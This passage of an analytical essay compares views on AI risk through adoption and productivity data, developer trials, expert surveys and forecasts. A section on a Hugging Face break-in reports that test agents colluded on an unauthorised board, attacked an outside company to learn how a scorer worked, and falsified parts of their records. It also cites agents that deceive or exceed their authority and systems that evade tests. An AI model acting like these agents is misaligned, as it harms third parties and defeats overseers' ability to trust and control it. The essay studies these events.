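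Repeating a test does not help if a system behaves differently when it knows that a failure would have consequences. A system planning Bostrom's treacherous turn could pass the same laboratory tests as a well-made tool. Researchers could learn more by reading a model's internal activity or by giving it a seemingly safe chance to escape supervision, though a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap.

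Bad behaviour is also ambiguous, because many of the tests last only hours or days and so provide little evidence about aims that would take months to pursue. An agent that cheats in one session and remembers nothing of it in the next has had no opportunity to show a long-term goal. As companies give agents lasting memory and continuing responsibilities, they will create the conditions in which such goals could appear, often before anyone has tested for them.

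The technology view also depends on what people outside the laboratory allow AI to do. In a test, the researchers decide what the agent may do, but nobody can predict from a benchmark score how much access a company under competitive pressure will later give it.

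## What deployed AI shows about adoption, output and incidents

Economists now have several years of records of how much work people choose to give AI. By the usual criteria, AI already looks like a general-purpose technology. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI is spreading widely, improving steadily and prompting related inventions such as new chips and coding tools. They also find that most American firms use it lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far.

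### Counting users and counting hours

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in their original essay that most of these people used it infrequently, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor were also wary of this popular comparison, which doesn't account for how many hours people spent on either technology or how much more it cost to buy a computer than to open a chatbot account.

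The economists who ran that survey have repeated it since. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that 27% of workers had used the technology for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. By 2025, 54.6% of adults under 65 used it for some purpose, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their newest figures for work:

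| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours that it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The 4.1% figure for 2024 is a little above the range Narayanan and Kapoor cited for the same summer, so these estimates are rough. All of them rely on workers' self-reports.

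Someone who asks a chatbot one question in a week counts as a user, just like someone who works with it all week. In a typical group of 100 workers with 40-hour weeks, about 39 used AI in 2026, but it assisted only 252 of the group's 4,000 weekly hours and saved 88. The average user therefore worked with AI for a little over six hours a week and saved a little over two.

Better models have not visibly increased the time workers save per hour of AI use. Workers reported saving about 23 minutes per hour of use in 2024 and about 21 minutes in 2026. Over the same period, leading models went from completing software tasks that take a skilled person less than an hour to completing tasks that take many hours. New users whose work is less suited to AI may have lowered the average, or people may still be using powerful systems for small jobs such as drafting emails.

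Occupational data also show wide but shallow use. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). That share reaches half in only 40% of occupations. For less than 3% of job tasks, at least half of the people who do the task use AI for it.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

About 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*. Around the same time, researchers from three central banks and Macquarie University surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries with identical questions. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of the executives said their businesses used AI.

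Part of the gap comes from what each survey counts. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the past two weeks. A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, although larger firms adopt AI more often. The executives could count any AI technology, including older machine-learning programs that process data.

Short-term movements can also mislead. In November 2025, after a recent fall in the Census figures, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* called demand "surprisingly flimsy". By July 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) described the same survey as trending upwards.

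The executives' survey also shows that adopting AI had changed most firms little. Respondents used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% never used it, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). About 89% saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity from 2023 to 2025, and more than 90% saw none on employment. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, but 60% expected no effect.

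Small firms that are keen on AI show a similar gap between using it and reorganising around it. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners had sought out business training, so they probably adopt AI more readily than most small-business owners.

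### Output and jobs

Building data centres raises economic output whether or not anyone uses them well. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how different the American economy would be without the boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP). About three-quarters of that money bought imports, which do not add to American GDP, so this spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Higher share prices, which lead people to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%.

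Furman deliberately leaves any gain from workers using AI out of his estimate. He thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

This is unsurprising given the survey figures. The share of hours saved rose by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters, or about a third of a point a year. Even if workers used all that time well, the effect would be hard to detect in productivity, which grows by around 2.5% a year and fluctuates for many other reasons. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that a stricter measure of productivity, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their existing workers and equipment, grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Carollo and colleagues add that most of the recent improvement in American productivity began before generative AI spread.

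Some evidence points the other way. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused it. The sectors most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, have tended to grow faster anyway. Soto and colleagues find that the productivity trends of more and less exposed sectors have stayed fairly consistent over time, whereas a widening gap between them would be better evidence that AI is raising productivity.

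National totals can hide changes in particular jobs. Carollo and colleagues see signs that AI has begun to affect people at the start of their careers and a few specific occupations, though they think most of the transition is probably still to come.

Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms exposed to AI are hiring fewer young workers without laying off existing staff. This can take a while to show up in unemployment figures, and the firms may later lack experienced workers because they trained too few people.

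### Trials with software developers

Experiments on particular tasks usually show larger gains than national statistics do. One likely reason, as Soto and colleagues note, is that faster coding does little for a firm whose delays come from other parts of its work.

Programmers can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on tasks from their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

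METR began a second trial that August with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to this reluctance.

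The missing tasks could make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each, which saves 26% of the total time. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

METR has since tried cheaper methods, each with its own bias. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their teams. The answers differ because people spend some of the time they save on less useful work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the lowest gains in value of any group. METR could inspect the finished work in two of the seven most extreme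 cases, and concluded that both respondents had exaggerated.

METR (2026) had a model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven staff members and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings on the assisted tasks ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The estimates exclude the rest of the working week, and some of the tasks might not have been worth doing without AI.

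Executives seem to share the developers' optimism. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that measured gains lagged behind the improvements executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, which can benefit a firm without reducing its workforce, and less from cost cutting.

Together, the trials suggest that AI slowed some expert programmers in early 2025 and now speeds many of them up, but don't establish by how much. The programmers who benefit most have become the hardest to study because they won't work without AI for an experiment.

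### Cautious and aggressive adopters

Who adopts AI first may matter more than averages across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect important decisions to change slowly because the institutions that make them are careful. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also describe a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

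The AI Futures Project replies that these examples belong to the AI of the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy a specialised system and train its staff to use it. A doctor can now open a chatbot without asking anyone. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matter far more than the average firm.

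The two sides are partly measuring different things. A hospital that installs an automatic alarm lets software trigger action across its wards, whereas a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. The 76% figure therefore shows that doctors consult AI, but not that they have given it authority over decisions. Informal use is still a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It bypasses the testing they expect to slow adoption, and a tired doctor may start to accept the advice without checking it.

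The evidence about governments and armed forces is thinner. According to the AI Futures Project, 51% of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week, and the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. Neither figure shows which decisions AI influenced, since an official might use AI every day to shorten memos, and a contract might pay for trials of tools that are never adopted.

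### Inside the laboratories

AI companies offer the best test of the AI Futures Project's claim, since they have the newest models, expert staff and few regulations to slow them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Electric motors took decades to spread that far through American factories. Anthropic's typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

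Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a standard economic formula to show that the effect on research is much smaller than eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI does nothing for the other half, an eightfold increase in code multiplies their total output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers his central estimate to about 2.5, partly because AI helps more with unimportant code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, the figure falls to around 2. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

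Research also needs computing power. One estimate that Kwa cites gives researchers' labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. A 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output would then speed up research as a whole by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

The AI Futures Project was right that laboratories would adopt AI very quickly. But the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also exist there, which is why eight times as much code produces less than twice as much progress. A 1.8-fold speedup in a couple of years is still much larger than the 2.2% of hours that AI saves across the workforce, and it adds to the effect of new chips. Kwa calculates that AI progress would be about five times as fast if companies had eight times as much computing power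 in two years and researchers became 3.5 times as productive.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar change among 41 OpenAI engineers who are main contributors to Codex, the company's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they completed work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. A model made these estimates, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit on the time saved.

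Engineers still direct this work. Narayanan observes that programmers first let AI generate whole programs from loose descriptions, then learned that production software needed more disciplined methods. In the title of a June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI has not replaced software engineers "and won't". The first part of that claim fits the evidence, but two years of rapid change in how engineers work are not enough to confirm the forecast.

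### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and caution about AI in hospitals and courts did not slow them. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent at the company. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

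Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete because of unintended faults in the test. They looked for a way to cheat but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers, a check that OpenAI had never implemented. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help everyone on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

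A defender of the superior-agent view would point to how well the agents worked together. Agents with different tasks came to seek the same means, including information, access and control over the records of their own actions, much as instrumental convergence predicts. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that the group could learn from the results. METR thinks the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified small parts of those records.

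The technology view attributes the agents' behavior to the design of the test. OpenAI gave the agents a score as their target, set them problems with no solution and failed to isolate them from one another. Wherever METR could identify a reason for the tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Solvable tasks, or a way to report a broken one, might have removed that reason, and stronger isolation would have prevented the agents from cooperating. Engineers already know how to make these kinds of changes.

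The technology view explains well where the aim came from, but it explains less well why agents helped one another, since an agent earned no points for sacrificing its own result. The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, though, because agents that recruited volunteers looked for those that had nearly used up their budgets or already believed they would fail.

A month before the attack, METR (2026) had reported that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks. METR knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios. The break-in is consistent with both findings, since the agents seem to have had no aims beyond the test. It also shows that an AI can seriously harm a company unrelated to its task without having a long-term goal.

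METR's account is limited in important ways, because OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details, and because the investigators relied on AI, which often made mistakes, to read most of the records. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say whether the agents would have kept the same aims if given different instructions, which is where the two views differ.

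### What slow effects imply about later systems

Models improved enormously between 2024 and 2026, yet the share of work hours saved rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This slow effect is good evidence against the forecast that better models will quickly and automatically transform employment. Anyone who expects the next improvement to have a sudden effect would need to explain why the previous ones did not.

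One possible explanation is that the last steps to be automated matter most. Suppose a job has ten steps of equal length. If AI makes five of them instant, a worker can do the job in half the time. If it makes nine instant, the job takes a tenth of the time, and if it can do all ten, the employer may not need a worker at all. A firm could therefore see modest gains for years and then a very large one. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the last steps often involve trust and legal responsibility, and that better models may not remove the need for either. Today's productivity figures are consistent with both accounts.

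Those figures also describe older systems, because the executives who reported no effect were looking back on 2023 to 2025, before agents could do a day's work. Soto and colleagues note that measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies arrived years after the investment, so the lack of measured gains in 2026 does not rule out large effects later. One could use that argument to explain a delay of any length, but they also propose signs to watch for, including faster productivity growth in the sectors most exposed to AI than elsewhere and a lasting change in the job market for exposed workers. If neither appears after several more years of heavy investment, the case for a rapid transformation will be much weaker.

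Adoption figures are weak evidence about dangers that do not depend on ordinary firms using AI. A laboratory can use AI to speed up its own research while most offices still use it to draft emails, and an agent that escapes its restrictions can do harm even if few firms have adopted AI. The agents at OpenAI began attacking another company within three days of setting up their message board, when AI was assisting with about 6% of American work hours.

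## What experts and forecasters believe and why they disagree

AI researchers' beliefs tend to group around the technology view and the superior-agent view. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters, which Field called "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

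Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts, and found most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Academics made up 66.3% of respondents, people in industry 16.3% and safety researchers 9.3%. These percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than all 111 respondents, which would mean that only eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry gave their occupation.

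Participants first rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four short texts, and rated the statements again. Field based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Five of the nine defined the clusters:

| Statement | Agreed | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
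| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% (78% in the abstract) | Agent |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | Agent |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | Tool |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% | Tool |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | Tool |

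Someone who agreed with one statement in a cluster was more likely to agree with the others, but the clusters are not two separate camps. Field counted correlations as low as 0.25, which means one answer may account for only about 6% of the variation in another. The share of respondents who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and the share who agreed that people overstate those risks add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Holders of the dominance doctrine, who expect superintelligence that its operators can control, also have no obvious place in the clusters.

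With a sample this size, the 77% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Nonresponse is a larger problem, because nine in ten people did not reply and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. The survey is reasonable evidence that these beliefs are correlated among machine-learning researchers, but it does not establish what share of the field holds them. Its figures for safety researchers come from a handful of people, mostly from one fellowship.

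### Whether sceptics have missed the argument

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and the other 63% had either only heard of it or never heard of it.

The people least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. For example, 41% of those who knew little about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always turn AI off. Only 15% of those who knew it well, or about four people out of 26, agreed. If the 26 included all eight safety researchers and none of them agreed, leaving them out would raise the share to about 22%.

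Familiarity with instrumental convergence made less difference. Among those who knew it well, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest, but the groups were so small that chance could easily explain the gap. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than result from that reading. And many of the 51% who expected self-preservation drives must have accepted the idea without knowing its name.

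In the reading test, which addressed the question more directly, each participant read one of four texts: Stuart Russell on alignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of rapid progress, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

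Long exposure to the arguments has also failed to persuade sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

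The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk was getting more attention after the release of GPT-4. Unfamiliarity cannot explain why these sceptics dismissed the danger, though it might explain why some conference authors do.

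### Which near-term questions divided the two groups

The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%, averaged over the possible answers.

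The institute gives an example of how informative a good question of this kind might be. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise that estimate to about 3.4%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%. Even after a yes, the sceptic's estimate would be far below the worried group's.

The groups also wanted different evidence. Worried participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The Hugging Face break-in is partly the kind of evidence sceptics wanted, although those agents broke in mainly to find out how a test was scored. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about progress in many of its abilities, did not strongly divide the groups.

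The sceptics and the worried participants also mostly agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

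The institute traced the gap to disagreements about four things: how soon AI would far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Such disagreements compound when a disaster requires several things to go wrong. If it required four, someone who gave each a 67% chance would put the overall risk at 20%, while someone who gave each 19% would put it at 0.13%.

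The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included a large fall in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly such changes could happen.

### Larger and newer surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes its 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2042 and the median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment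 rose from 5% to 10%.

Individual estimates vary widely around these medians. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, the answer was 2098, even though machines that outperformed humans at every task could presumably do every job.

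The 2024 survey also had a response rate of about 10%, with 1,580 responses analysed from nearly 20,000 invitations. It probably included too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found participants. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject estimated the risk at 50.5% on average before it began, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

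The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of superforecasters and experts, who include economists, AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts thought in spring 2026 that AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, with a 35% chance. They gave another 35% to larger impacts, with 24% for one like agriculture's and 11% for one like the rise of humans. The scale measures only the size of the impact, so an expert could choose the highest level and still expect people to remain in control.

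The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance by then.

Forecasts of what a panel will later say are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. Its *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario as the closest match.

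A small October 2026 poll shows how much the definition of AGI matters. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of 103 AI researchers thought AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought it still required a fundamental breakthrough. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but most thought the main dangers were how people would use AI and how it would affect society.

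### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that an expert panel disagreed in 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave odds of about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected such a result around 2054. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved one in September 2026. Levent Alpöge proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude that November.

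Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. This makes the forecasting record of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration a weaker reason to trust them. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their errors were mostly about what AI could do, although they also underestimated AI companies' revenue growth.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a similar record. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay about 2026 "eerily accurate", but add that he has conceded his predictions were mostly wrong about the direction of social effects. Someone who predicts technical progress well may therefore be much less reliable about its effects on society.

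### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its AI forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

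The AI Futures Project changed its timelines several times in 2026. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that the group had lengthened them by January, when Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, said that people were beginning to notice the "enormous inertia" of the real world. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened them, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened them slightly again in August.

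| 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| January | Fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 |
| April | Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The main reason for the November change was a METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and combined the results of many tests, most with checkable answers, into a single score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

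Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is about 0.7, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues had thought this very unlikely. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

They then projected the trend in several ways. Staff reports of their own productivity point to mid-2028, while Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks point to late 2027. The group's full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup, and a later date when the simulations must also match a smaller speedup in May. The group acknowledges that self-reports may be too optimistic, which fits METR's finding that technical workers exaggerated their gains.

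The 1.7 figure is uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of test questions, the recent pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. With the same 80% share, the speedup from AI would range from a barely noticeable 1.08-fold to 2.5-fold. The score also measures performance on well-specified tests, where models do best, and may overstate their progress in research judgement. However, Kwa's formula gave a similar estimate, about 1.8, when applied to the increase in code written by Anthropic's engineers.

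Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence because Anthropic removed it from the public report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data could help competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Some critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

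*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If Sentinel also relied mainly on METR's report, the two revisions would count as one piece of evidence. Many of the warnings that followed may also not be independent, because they came from a small community whose members often know one another.

### Why the same evidence moves people differently

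Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, or to understand one worldview when committed to another. Their view depends on a long series of human decisions coming between a new AI ability and its impact on society. A compromise between two dates for superhuman AI would not settle whether those decisions will come between them.

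The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher matters because it could start a feedback loop that soon overwhelms human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would bring progress at the first of four stages but leave the limits on the later stages in place. The AI Futures Project therefore sees a 1.7-fold speedup as reason to call urgently for a pause, while Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the same number and still expect adaptation to take decades.

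How far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would be if the other side were right. Each side can explain the other's favourite evidence without changing its own account. AI's impressive results in mathematics are no reason to abandon the technology view if its defenders also expected rapid gains in ability. Similarly, people who hold the superior-agent view can accept slow productivity growth if they expected AI to transform laboratories before offices.

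Even when people agree on how to interpret a result, their estimates can move further apart. Suppose a test result is four times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it will not. Someone who had put the risk at 20% should raise their estimate to 50%, and someone who had put it at 0.12% should raise theirs to about 0.48%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to almost 50.

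The starting points come partly from general beliefs about the world. In the 2023 collaboration, sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and doubted that arguments with many logical steps were useful for forecasting. The worried participants trusted such arguments more and began from the history of humans driving less intelligent species to extinction. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, so people who trust different peers may react differently to the same news.

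Recursive self-improvement is the question most likely to bring the camps closer, because Narayanan makes an exception for it. But his exception requires a discontinuity. If the pace rose from 1.7 times its old level to three times, the AI Futures Project might be convinced that recursive self-improvement had begun, while Narayanan could still see the rise as the ordinary progress of a very useful research tool.

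## Whether past technological leads let states dominate others

If AI self-improvement gave one country a large lead, that country might use it against the others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence. The first came with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations began to grow much faster than the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). European states went on to rule much of Africa and Asia.

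Past technological leads have brought some states economic leadership, which here means having the most productive large economy. They have also let states coerce weaker countries into accepting terms, or even foreign rule, that they would otherwise refuse. No lead has let a state dominate all its rivals, which is a much higher standard because it requires overpowering the strongest as well as the weak.

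### Ding's theory of economic leadership

The usual explanation of how technology changes the ranking of great powers is the leading-sector theory. According to this theory, a technological revolution creates a few fast-growing industries, and the country that makes the main breakthroughs gains a near-monopoly in them, which makes it the leading economy. A government that accepts this theory will fund frontier research, train a small scientific elite and try to stop its best technology from leaking abroad.

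The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagrees in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that leadership goes to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, even if another state invented it. Suppose a new industry makes up 5% of an economy. Tripling output in that industry raises total output by 10%, while using the same technology to raise output by 20% in the rest of the economy raises total output by 19%.

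Ding thinks states spread a technology at different speeds mainly because they differ in "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. A few inventors can create a better engine, but thousands of competent people have to fit engines to mills, mines and workshops. In the first industrial revolution, British workers got this training from night lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the third, American students got it from computer science degrees. Productivity gains typically arrive decades after the technology appears, as they did when factories electrified.

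Ding's claim is narrower than his book's title may suggest. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy institute in Brussels, he said the book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. In it, he examines how technology, if it did drive Britain's rise, made Britain the leader in productivity and economic efficiency. His theory is therefore about economic leadership, and a state could lead in productivity without being able to coerce others.

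### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories on three periods:

| Period | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| **First industrial revolution:** Britain takes the lead | Britain led in textiles and steam engines | Machinery spread through many British industries |
| **Second:** the United States overtakes Britain | Germany's strength in chemicals should have put it ahead | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing |
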